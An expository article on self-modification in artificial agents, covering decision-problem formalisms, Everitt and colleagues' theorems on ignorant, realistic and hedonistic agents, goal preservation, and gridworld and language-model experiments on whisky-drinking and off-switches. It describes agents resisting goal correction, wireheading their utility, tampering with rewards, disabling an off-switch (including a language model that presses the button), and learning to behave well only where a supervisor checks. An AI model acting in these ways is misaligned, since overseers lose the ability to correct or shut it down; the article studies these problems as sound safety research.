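# Self-modification in artificial agents: what an agent can change about itself and how each change alters its decision problem

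## Agents, decision problems and the parts of an agent that can change

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program or a robot that carries parcels round an office building. Self-modification is any change to the agent that results from its own action. An agent may change its rule for choosing actions, the numbers in its memory, its learning procedure, its goal or its physical body. The agent need not intend the change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) includes as examples both a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer.

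The idea of a machine that changes its own program is about as old as the modern computer. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) described to the London Mathematical Society the Automatic Computing Engine, which he was then designing, and asked his audience to imagine that its "instruction tables" (its programs) could modify themselves if good reason arose. After a while the instructions might have changed out of all recognition, yet the machine might still produce the results its builders first wanted, only much more efficiently. Turing compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work, and he thought one would then have to regard the machine as showing intelligence. He also said that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides a mechanism for learning from experience, "but this of course does not get us very far." Jack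 Copeland, who reprints the lecture in *The Essential Turing* (2004), calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) use the remark as the epigraph to their preprint, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, but stop the quotation just before that caveat. They gave an open language model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights (the stored numbers that determine its answers), its graded answers to practice maths problems and a limited number of trial runs, and they blocked all the usual training methods. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. In five of the eight sessions in that series, the model withdrew its edit and left its weights unchanged. Smaller models of the same family did worse. The smallest made no edit, and the two middle sizes badly damaged themselves.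 An agent can therefore have full access to its own instructions and still be unable to use that access well, which is roughly what Turing's caveat suggests.

### The decision problem

To say what a change does to an agent, one first needs a description of what the agent faces. The usual one comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state and gives out a reward, which is a single number. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, put the world's whole side of this exchange into one function:

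p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s.

If those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, the system is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, recharge. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case the robot has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3. Although the battery is inside the robot, its charge is part of the environment's state in this description.

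Now take a simpler machine, a delivery robot that carries parcels along the corridors of an office building and earns a reward of 1 at every step. Added up without end, its rewards come to infinity, so reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. The robot's total is then

G = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

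The terms after the first add up to γ times the whole sum, so G = 1 + γG, which gives G = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. About 6.5 of that comes from the first ten steps, so the robot is fairly short-sighted.

That 10 is the robot's value, the total reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards discounted. Value depends on how the agent will act later as well as on its current state. If the same robot in the same building delivers for five steps and then stands still for good, earning nothing, its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561, or about 4.1. The robot has the same decision problem in both cases, because the decision problem consists of the states, actions, observations, consequences and rewards, which stay the same whatever the robot chooses. Its position within the problem is the state it occupies (third floor, battery half full) or its belief about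 that state.

A real robot needs a belief because it seldom knows the state. Its camera may show a grey corridor that looks the same on the third floor as on the fourth. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) distinguishes an MDP, in which the agent observes the state directly, from a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which it receives only an observation. When several states produce the same observation, the agent needs memory to tell them apart. A robot that remembers starting on the third floor and taking the lift up one storey can work out that it is on the fourth. The right action therefore depends on the history, meaning the sequence of actions and observations so far.

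Everitt and colleagues work with histories throughout and drop the Markov assumption. For them a policy is a rule that maps every possible history to an action, including the many histories that will never occur. They state the goal over histories too. A utility function u gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy after history h satisfies

V(h) = expected value of [u(h′) + γV(h′)],

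where h′ is h extended by the policy's next action and by whatever the agent then perceives. Reward is a special case, in which u just reads off the latest reward. The general form is worth its extra weight because a utility function can take the agent's own actions into account. A designer can then write down a goal that the agent does not achieve merely by tampering with its reward signal.

### Why the standard picture leaves the agent out

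The usual diagram of an agent and its environment has two boxes, with one arrow carrying actions from the agent to the environment and another carrying observations (with any reward) back. Everitt and colleagues note that actions in this setup affect only the environment, and that the agent is affected only through what it perceives. An action can move a parcel or drain a battery, but it cannot change the agent's policy, the rule that picks its actions, because the policy is not part of the environment. To allow such changes, they let each action also select the policy for the next step.

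The second gap is on the agent's side of the diagram. Abel and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP and its relatives, but no standard model of an agent. The diagram shows the agent as a box with no parts inside, so it gives no way to specify which part of the agent changes.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal ideal of general intelligence, is the purest example of the standard picture. It assigns some probability to every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist. It interacts with the world from outside, and although its actions adapt to what it perceives, nothing in the world can overwrite its policy. They report the common comparison with a person playing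 a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is computing him.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call that player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, who is playing real life. Alexei can treat himself as an indivisible atom, whereas Emmy is made of the same material as everything around her. She can therefore improve herself, but she has to worry about whether a change really is an improvement and whether it will disturb her original goals. An agent like Emmy, whose own workings are part of the environment it acts in, is an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant say that such agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their world, can reason about themselves and self-improve, and are made of parts similar to those of their surroundings. They note that these four features are intertwined. For instance, an agent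 can improve itself because it has parts.

In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a series of models, the last of which treats the agent as only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out another problem. A world may contain a second agent much like the first, but a world containing another AIXI falls outside the class of environments that AIXI considers.

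The two-box diagram can still describe an embedded agent. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) build the agent out of the environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells that change colour according to their eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of the environment, with some cells for input, some for output and some for its internal state. They prove that if the input cells are the only outside influence on the internal state over some fixed number of steps, the patch behaves exactly like an agent facing a POMDP. The condition is quite demanding. A delivery robot whose gripper can reach its own memory board fails it, because the robot's internal state depends on the gripper as well as on the input.

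### Four targets and their symbols

The same work supplies a way to specify what is inside the agent. The agent receives an input x and produces an output π(x; θ), where the parameters θ (theta) are stored numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. A learning rule then uses the old parameters and the input to compute new parameters, θ′ = U(θ, x). Lewandowski and colleagues write the rule with a small u, but this report uses a capital to avoid confusion with the utility function.

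An agent's body consists of its sensors, actuators, shape and hardware. The sensors turn the state of the world into the input x, and the actuators turn the output into an effect on the world. Sutton and Barto would normally count a robot's motors and sensors as part of its environment, though they add that the boundary between agent and environment can vary with the purpose. The symbols stay the same wherever the boundary is drawn.

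In a simple example, the delivery robot takes either the left or the right corridor every morning. The example leaves out, for now, the consequences of a wrong choice. The robot's only parameter is a number θ, which starts at 0. The robot outputs "left" if θ is 0 or more and "right" if it is negative. Every evening it receives an input indicating whether the left corridor was clear that day, and U adds 1 to θ if it was clear and subtracts 1 if it was blocked.

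On the first evening the report is "blocked", so θ drops to −1 and the robot goes right the next morning. Its current behaviour map, the mapping from present input to action that the parameters implement now, has changed, but its policy is the same, because "go left unless blocked evenings outnumber clear ones" correctly described the robot on both mornings. In any agent of this kind, U produces the parameters at step t from the starting parameters and the inputs so far, so π, U and the starting θ together determine what the agent will do after every possible history h. This complete rule is the agent's policy, written Π(h) = π(xₜ; θₜ). Learning changes θ, and can thereby change the current behaviour map, but it does not change Π.

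Everitt and colleagues make the same observation about Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms that learn how much reward each action brings in each state. The map from states to actions changes as the agent learns, but the agent follows a single policy throughout. Sutton and Barto call this changing map the "policy", so in their terms experience changes the policy. The two accounts differ only in what they call a policy.

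| What changes | Symbol it touches | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Body | the steps from state to x and from output to effect | a new camera, or faster wheels |
| Parameters | θ | the robot writes 5 over the stored 0 |
| Learning rule | U | a blocked evening now subtracts 3 |
| Policy | Π | a fixed timetable replaces the counting |

(The goal u can change as well, and Everitt and colleagues treat that case alongside changes of policy.)

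The rows are not independent. Suppose the robot changes θ from 0 to 5 on its first morning. It still goes left that day, and its current behaviour map looks unchanged. But it would now take six blocked evenings in a row, instead of one, to make it go right, so its policy is different. A new learning rule can also change later behaviour without any visible change at first. After one blocked evening and two clear ones, the old rule leaves θ at 1 and the robot goes left. If a blocked evening subtracts 3 instead, θ is −1 and the robot goes right. A new rule can also change θ without ever changing what the robot does. If every evening counts for 2 instead of 1, still starting from 0, then after the first report θ always differs from its value under the old rule, except when both are 0. The robot still acts the same because only the sign of θ matters.

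Faster wheels do not change the robot's parameters, its learning rule or its function from inputs to outputs, but the output "forward" now moves the robot two metres instead of one.

The language model of Fan and colleagues is an unusual agent because it has no working learning rule in ordinary use. Once training ends, U(θ, x) = θ, so nothing the model reads changes its weights. Instead, it edits θ through an action that replaces some of the weights with new values. The model making the edit keeps its old weights for the whole session. The new weights are used only in the trial runs it requests and, if it submits the edit, in the version that replaces it.

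## Changing the policy

In the standard two-box picture, no action lets an agent change its own policy. Everitt and colleagues add that possibility by splitting each action into a pair (w, p), where w is a world action, such as driving forward or turning left, and p names the policy the agent will follow from the next step on. At step t, the current policy Πₜ picks the pair (w, p), the world responds to w, and the policy named p becomes Πₜ₊₁, which picks the next pair. If a policy always names itself, the agent never changes, and they call that policy non-modifying. If there is only one name to choose from, the model reduces to an ordinary agent.

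Not every policy can have a name. A policy assigns an action to every history, and in this model both actions and histories contain names. Suppose there are three names and a single world action. After one step the agent could be in at least three histories, one for each name it might have chosen, and a policy has to choose one of the three names in each. That makes at least 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies, and only three of them can have names. Adding more names widens the gap. Even infinitely many names would not be enough. Let D be a policy that, whenever the last name chosen was p, does something different from what the policy named p would do after the same history. D differs from every named policy, so it has no name.

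A natural set of names is the set of all computer programs, with an interpreter that turns each program into the policy it computes. Some policies have no name, but this matters little because Everitt and colleagues also prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

An agent that only learns follows one policy throughout, so in this model it would output the same name p at every step. Examples are the delivery robot with its evening reports and agents that use Q-learning or SARSA.

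For any self-modifying agent, Everitt and colleagues construct an ordinary policy, over world actions alone, that behaves the same way and has the same value. For example, the robot that delivers for five steps and then stands still has a value of about 4.1, whether its policy always included a stop after five deliveries or it named standing still as its next policy at the fifth step. The building, the parcels and the rewards are the same in both cases, so a change of policy alters what the agent will do but not its decision problem.

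This result depends on the assumption, which Everitt and colleagues make throughout, that the agent's beliefs about its next observation and all utility functions depend only on past world actions and observations, not on which policies the agent has named. The assumption is reasonable if nothing outside the agent can look into it, but it fails in environments that read the agent's policy. It also means that the utility function cannot penalize self-modification itself. Everitt and colleagues consider this an advantage because some changes are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the program faster without essentially changing its behaviour.

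### Three ways to value a change

The agent can change its goal too. In that version of the model, each action pairs a world action with a new utility function, and the agent then follows whatever policy is best by the new function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface and whose reward depends on making legal moves and winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move. The command sets its utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board, so the program no longer has a reason to win.

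Whether an agent makes a change like this depends on how it calculates the value of the change. The calculation needs a policy to predict the later actions and a utility function to score the results, and for each of these the agent could use the current one or the new one. Let Π and u be the current policy and utility function, Π′ and u′ the ones after the change, and h′ the history one step later. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

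- Ignorant: expected value of [u(h′) + γV(h′)], where V assumes that Π goes on choosing the actions and u goes on scoring them.
- Realistic: expected value of [u(h′) + γV(h′)], where V assumes that Π′ chooses the actions and u scores them.
- Hedonistic: expected value of [u′(h′) + γV(h′)], where V scores each later step by the utility function in force at that time.

The paper's hedonistic formula uses Π to predict later actions, but Everitt and colleagues note that their result about it also holds with Π′.

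Suppose the delivery robot can plug itself into a terminal and install a patch. Plugging in gives a reward of 2 in that step, whereas a delivery would have given 1. The patch then leaves the robot idle forever and changes its goal so that every step counts as 3, starting with the installation step. With a discount factor of 0.9, refusing the patch and continuing to deliver has a value of 10.

| Agent | Whose policy acts later | Whose goal scores the steps | Value of installing | Choice |
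|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | current | current | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 | installs |
| Realistic | new | current | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | refuses |
| Hedonistic | either | new | 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 | installs |

Installing the patch is worth 2 by the robot's original goal, because an idle robot delivers nothing. Only the realistic robot calculates this value. Everitt and colleagues define an agent's performance the same way, using its initial utility function and what it will actually do.

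The ignorant robot counts 9 points from later deliveries that the patched robot will never make. It would install the patch for any payment above 1, because it compares the payment only with the delivery it gives up in that step. The realistic robot would install it only for a payment above 10. The payment makes no difference to the hedonistic robot, because the new goal scores the installation step as 3 regardless.

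The patch example differs from the 2016 model in two small ways. Everitt and colleagues keep utilities between 0 and 1, and dividing every number here by 3 would do the same without changing any choice. Their agent can also combine any world action with any named policy, whereas here plugging in comes with the new policy. A realistic robot that could separate the two would plug in, collect the 2 and keep its own policy, for a total of 2 + 9 = 11.

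### The theorems and their limits

By Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent's policy is optimal if it always sets the utility function to a constant 1, whatever it does in the world. Utility cannot exceed 1 per step, so no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that maximum. According to Everitt and colleagues, in the worst case the agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its maximal score and could be hard to switch off. It might equally stop caring whether anyone switches it off. They do not work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

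By Theorem 15, the ignorant formula gives the same value to two policies that are identical except that, after one particular history, they name different successors while taking the same world action. This is because beliefs and utilities don't depend on the name, and the formula assumes that the current policy will continue whichever successor is named. The agent is therefore indifferent between keeping its policy and replacing it with a terrible one. It does not seek out harmful changes, but it has no reason to avoid them, so a small incentive or an arbitrary way of breaking ties can determine which it chooses.

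Theorem 16 applies to a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal by the realistic formula. At every later step, whatever the agent has observed, the policy then in force picks an action as good, by the original utility function, as the one the first policy would have picked. The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and could now name a successor that would act worse than the first policy after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, naming this successor has a lower expected value than naming the first policy. If the observation has one chance in a hundred and the bad action would lose 1 point, the loss is 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009. The agent could avoid the loss by taking the same world action and naming the first policy, so an agent that acts optimally does not name the flawed successor.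 The next policy is then optimal too, and the same argument applies to the step after it.

The guarantee is on-policy, meaning that it covers only histories that the agent's own actions lead to. If the robot never drives into the basement, it may adopt a policy that includes smashing parcels after driving there, because that part of the policy doesn't change its expected value. Everitt and colleagues think such parts of a policy should never affect what the agent does. But the theorem covers every sequence of observations, however unlikely, so the guarantee still holds if a caretaker carries the robot down to the basement.

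Theorem 16 also does not rule out the agent tampering with its observations. The realistic chess player will not rewrite its utility function, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it might still alter the chess program so that the program gives a high reward without a win.

They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since these agents choose actions by the same formula that measures their performance. The assumption that the first policy is optimal matters more. An optimal policy can't be improved, so the theorem can show only that the agent's changes do no harm. A real robot does have room to improve. Suppose installing a different patch stops deliveries for one step and then lets the robot deliver one and a half times as much. The realistic value of installing it is 0 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, compared with 10 for leaving the policy unchanged, so the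 realistic robot installs the patch, provided it can predict what the changed robot would do.

### Goal preservation

Before these theorems were proved, Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that any sufficiently intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goals. As Everitt and colleagues restate his argument, a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self is still working towards it, so the agent will prevent changes to its goal system.

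Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, calls Omohundro's paper closely reasoned but non-mathematical, and proves a version of the claim. In his model, as in the later one, a policy picks an action together with the next policy. The agent values each pair by its current utility function and by what the next policy would do, so it is realistic in the 2016 paper's sense. Hibbard's Proposition 4 states that the agent always picks its own policy as its successor. For another policy to be strictly better after some action, it would have to be strictly better after at least one of the observations that could follow. But the agent's own policy, by definition, already picks the best available pair after each observation, so no other policy can be strictly better.

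Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He defends the third assumption by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain. Everitt and colleagues don't need that assumption, because their realistic agent's changes are harmless however it breaks ties. They also note that Hibbard's result would hold for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent values all successors equally, so if it changes only for a strict improvement, it stays as it is. The rule offers little protection, though, once a change comes with a reward. The ignorant robot calculates 11 for the idle patch and 10 for refusing, so it sees the patch as a strict improvement.

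Omohundro presents goal preservation as something that follows from intelligence, whereas Everitt and colleagues make it depend on two conditions. The agent must anticipate the consequences of changing itself, and it must judge them by its current utility function. The argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would meet both conditions has some force for the ignorant robot but much less for the hedonistic one. The ignorant robot gets a fact about its own future wrong and might find this out, although Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could know all about self-modification and still choose by the ignorant formula. The hedonistic robot uses a different standard to judge its future, and its 30 correctly predicts how it will score that future, so there is no mistake for more intelligence to expose.

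Hibbard also notices that an agent evaluating a change by looking ahead has to use its existing predictions, so it cannot recognise the advantage of a more accurate way of predicting. It has to improve its predictions by looking back at the record of what happened, which in his framework it already does as part of ordinary learning.

### What a realistic agent resists

Everitt and colleagues list three drawbacks of judging everything by the present goal. The first is that the agent resists correction. Suppose the robot's designers notice that it throws parcels to save time, and they offer it a new goal that counts only undamaged ones. With the new goal it would handle parcels carefully and deliver half as many. By its present goal, that is worth 0.5 per step, or 5 in total, compared with 10 if it refuses. The realistic robot therefore refuses, for the same reason it refused the idle patch.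 Researchers call an agent that accepts such correction corrigible, and a realistic agent is not corrigible by default.

A similar problem arises if the designers want the robot to learn its goal gradually from people. If the robot learns by replacing its utility function as evidence comes in, it judges each future replacement by the function it has today, so it would rather stop learning. Designers could instead write a single utility function that specifies from the start how people's later reactions affect the score of a history. A robot with that function has no such reason to stop listening, because a version of itself that ignored people's reactions would score worse by the function it already has.

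The robot also has a reason to stop exploring. Suppose it picks a random corridor at one step in ten and expects to earn nothing at those steps. It then expects 0.9 per step, which is worth 9 in total, and naming a policy without the random choices would raise this to 10. The random choices are meant to protect the robot when its beliefs about the building are wrong, but it uses those same beliefs to calculate their value, so it counts only the lost reward.

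### Whisky and gold

All of these results assume that the agent knows what each change would do to it. Everitt and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption next, so that an agent would have to learn the consequences. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small test of that situation in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent moves around a grid one cell at a time and loses 1 point per step. A gold coin gives 50 points and ends the episode. A flask of whisky on the direct route to the gold gives 5 points, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of its moves that it makes at random, to 0.9 (from 0.2 in the experiments). The agent also receives a signal that shows whether it has drunk the whisky.

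*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses a version of this grid in which the safe detour takes six steps and earns 50 − 6 = 44. The direct route takes four steps and passes through the flask, so it would earn 50 + 5 − 4 = 51 if drinking did not affect the agent's movement. After drinking, however, the agent moves in a random one of four directions nine times in ten, so it goes the way it intended with a probability of only 0.1 + 0.9 × ¼ = 0.325.

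Leike and colleagues used the test to compare two ways of learning. Both keep an estimate of the total reward that follows each action in each state, and after every step they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (estimate for the best next action)
- SARSA: reward + γ × (estimate for the next action actually taken)

Q-learning is off-policy, which means it learns about the best policy even while the agent follows a different one. SARSA is on-policy, so it learns about the policy the agent is following. From the cell just past the flask, the best next action is still to walk towards the gold, so Q-learning estimates the value of drinking at close to the 51 that a steady walker would get, while SARSA's estimate includes the effect of the agent's stumbling after it drinks.

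The main learner in the study was Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning. Leike and colleagues trained it for a million steps in each of 20 runs and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow drank the whisky, but when they swapped in the SARSA target, it learned to walk around the flask and earned more reward. The result depended on how many steps of real reward the target added up before using an estimate. Rainbow normally uses several, but with three it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so they cut the number to one. They left their other learner, A2C, out of this test because it has no exploration rate for the whisky to change.

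Q-learning closely resembles the ignorant agent, since it values drinking as if the agent would still follow its intended policy afterwards. SARSA is close to the realistic agent because it values drinking by what the altered agent does. But SARSA has no model of itself, so it can't predict the effect of drinking before trying it. It has to drink and stumble many times before its estimates fall. This kind of learning would therefore not help with a change that an agent can make only once, like the patch that leaves the robot idle forever.

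### When something alters the agent's actions

Leike and colleagues explained the difference by the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation does not hold in general. They extend the Markov decision process with one more function:

P(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent performs action a in state s when its policy is π.

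Here π is a rule that maps states to actions, as is usual in reinforcement learning. In an ordinary problem, the agent performs the action given by π. In the extended problem, the agent may fail to perform that action because a supervisor overrides it, a damaged motor fails, or whisky randomizes its moves.

The extension makes SARSA's target ambiguous. The target uses the next action, but the action the policy picks can now differ from the one the agent performs. Langlois and Everitt therefore test two on-policy versions. Virtual SARSA uses the action the policy picks, and empirical SARSA uses the one the agent performs. They also test an evolution strategy, which treats the policy as a black box, tries variations and moves towards those that produce more total reward.

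They prove that Q-learning and virtual SARSA, provided they try every action in every state often enough, both end up with the policy that would be best if nothing altered the agent's actions. For Q-learning, this is because the equations it solves contain only rewards, state transitions and the best next action, so the solution cannot depend on the function P. Empirical SARSA, if it converges, learns the true value of each action given later alterations, but ignores any alteration of the action it is choosing. A method that maximises total reward directly, as the evolution strategy is meant to do, accounts for all alterations, including those to the current action, and can even learn to behave well only where a supervisor is checking.

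The experiments agreed with the proofs. On a smaller whisky grid, two cells high and four wide, Q-learning and virtual SARSA drank the whisky, while empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy went around it. Langlois and Everitt biased the drunken moves away from the gold because random moves do less harm on a small grid. Drinking in their version also mixes random moves into whatever policy the agent supplies, whereas in the original it raises the agent's own exploration rate. The penalty for drinking therefore differs from the original, but the test still separates the two versions of SARSA, and the on-policy label cannot explain why only one of them drinks.

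The same four learners also faced an off-switch. In this grid, also from Leike and colleagues, the route to the goal passes through a cell where an interruption has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. By Gallego's step counts, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the agent isn't interrupted, while pressing the button first takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted agent loses 1 point per step until the limit of 100 steps. Leaving the button alone earns ½ × 42 + ½ × (−100) = −29 on average, so an agent that only maximizes reward should press it. The designers want an agent that leaves the button alone and neither seeks nor avoids interruption.

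| Learner | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off-switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | yes | no |
| Virtual SARSA | yes | no |
| Empirical SARSA | no | yes |
| Evolution strategy | no | yes |

None of the learners does what the designers want in both tests. A learner that ignores alterations to its actions accepts interruption but also harms itself. Taking the alterations into account prevents the harm but makes the learner resist interruption, so the realistic agent's resistance to correction also appears in trained systems.

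Langlois and Everitt describe a solution that depends on which action the learner records. Suppose a drunken agent tries to go right and stumbles left. If it records "left", the stumble counts as an alteration of its action, and Q-learning ignores it. If it records "right", Q-learning treats the stumble as part of the environment, like a slippery floor, and learns to avoid the flask. A designer who knows which alterations are harmful and which are legitimate can therefore have the agent record the intended action for the harmful ones and the executed action for the legitimate ones. Leike and colleagues had already found that Rainbow ignored the off-switch, as theory predicted, only after they changed their code so that it learned from the action the interruption imposed instead of the one it had proposed. The method works only if the alteration depends on nothing but what the policy does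 in the current state.

### Language models on the same grids

Two studies from 2026 give these grids to language models as text. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models without training them on the task and count whisky and gold as nearly solved. The models' average rewards ranged from 43.81 to 47.87, and they estimate the maximum at about 45. For this grid they report only rewards, not whether the models drank, and the highest score is suspicious. If the layout and rewards match the version in which a sober run earns at most 44 and a drunken one at most 51, GPT-5-mini could average 47.87 only by drinking in more than half of its episodes and then walking almost straight to the gold. That would be very unlikely if the whisky made nine in ten of its moves random. A language model has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise, so drinking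 impairs it only if the environment scrambles its moves. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that these models avoid harmful changes to themselves.

Gallego's environment does scramble the moves. He tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and described the flask to them only as an item worth 5 points. Each model wrote out all its moves for an episode in advance, so it could not adjust after drinking, which makes the whisky more damaging than in the original. With a fixed prompt, both models took the item every time and earned about 1 point. In another condition, the model looked back over three episodes and their rewards, wrote itself a set of rules, and tried again. Both models then learned to go round the flask, after a single round, and earned about 44. Like SARSA, they had to suffer the consequences first, though three episodes were enough where Rainbow had a million steps.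 (The rules are a form of learning. The model's weights and the procedure for writing rules stayed the same throughout, so the policy over histories did too.)

On the off-switch grid, Claude pressed the button from the start and kept pressing it when it reflected on reward alone. Like empirical SARSA, it therefore avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Gemini's scores on that grid were low under every method, so its results are hard to interpret. Gallego then added a warning, a single bit that marked a step as dangerous without giving a reason. With the warnings, Claude left the button alone and still avoided the whisky. On the off-switch grid, the warning went off whenever the model stepped on the button, so the signal already included someone's judgement that disabling the switch was wrong.

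## Changing the parameters

Gallego's models changed their behaviour while their weights stayed the same. The reverse is also possible. For example, the model f(x) = w₁ × w₂ × x has only two weights, and changing them from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25) doesn't affect its behaviour. Both pairs multiply to 1, so the model returns its input unchanged in either case, and no test input will show a difference.

Now give both versions the same lesson, that for the input 1 the output should have been 2. The standard learning rule is gradient descent, which measures the error with a loss, here ½(f − 2)², and moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the input 1, the rule is

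new w₁ = w₁ + 0.1 × (2 − f) × w₂

new w₂ = w₂ + 0.1 × (2 − f) × w₁

Both versions start with an output of 1, so 2 − f is 1 for both.

| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 |
| (4, 0.25) | 1 | (4.025, 0.65) | about 2.62 |

The version with equal weights covers about a fifth of the distance to the target, and the version with lopsided weights overshoots. Each weight changes by an amount proportional to the other. The 4 therefore raises the 0.25 by 0.4, and the model then multiplies that increase by roughly 4 again. Starting from (10, 0.1), which gives the same initial behavior, the output would jump to about 11.

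Changing an agent's weights from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25) would therefore change its policy over histories, just as writing 5 over the stored 0 did for the delivery robot. Someone who checked only the agent's answers would miss this. But swapping 4 and 0.25 would not change the agent's behavior, now or after any amount of training, because the rule treats the two weights alike. And if the agent has stopped learning, like a language model with frozen weights, (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) are equivalent unless someone resumes its training.

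### Side effect or action

Agents can get new weights in several ways, which differ in whether the agent chooses the change. The delivery robot doesn't choose it, although its actions might influence the result. If it received a report only on the corridor it had used that day, its choice of corridor would determine what it could learn that evening. But its method for picking a corridor doesn't account for the effect on θ, so any influence it has on the change is a side effect.

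An agent has more control if it chooses its own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets a language model do this. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage. A fixed procedure then trains the model on the passage and those statements, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy is the reward for the self-edit. An outer loop scores five self-edits for each of 50 passages in this way, then trains the model to write more like the best ones.

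The test used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding its own statements to the training data raised the score to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the model wrote better statements and scored 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1. In another experiment, a smaller model chose how to vary its training examples for a set of grid puzzles, along with settings such as the learning rate. The outer loop raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. This test covered only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, and Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right training.

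In SEAL, a self-edit is an action, and its reward depends on how the model performs with the new weights. The outer loop evaluates each candidate edit by applying it and testing the result; the model does not work out the effect before writing the edit. Each evaluation takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 250 candidates in a round take two or three hours if they run one at a time. Like SARSA in the whisky example, SEAL learns which changes are good from changes it has already tried.

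Zweiger and colleagues also point out that the reward for a self-edit depends on the model's weights when it generated the edit. Training on a list of facts may improve an early version of the model but not a later one that has already learned them. The state of this learning problem is therefore the passage together with θ, although the model receives only the passage as input. This makes θ part of the state as well as part of the agent, where the usual two-box picture puts it. Rewards collected with old weights go out of date, so SEAL always computes them with the current model.

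Even in SEAL, some of the change is a side effect, because the reward depends only on the model's answers to questions about the new passage, not on whether it retains what it already knew. When Zweiger and colleagues applied a long series of self-edits, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. SEAL's self-edits also only supply data and settings to a fixed update procedure, whereas *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) allows a self-edit, in principle, to be any executable update procedure.

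### A model that edits its own weights

Fan and colleagues removed the training procedure, so every new parameter value has to come from code the model writes. At the start of a session, the model answers 256 practice maths problems and receives the graded answers, along with a message that the weights it is about to edit are its own. In the 27-billion-parameter model's first session, 61.7% of the answers were right and 35.2% reached the limit of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) without finishing. About 3% finished with a wrong answer, so nearly all the failures were unfinished answers.

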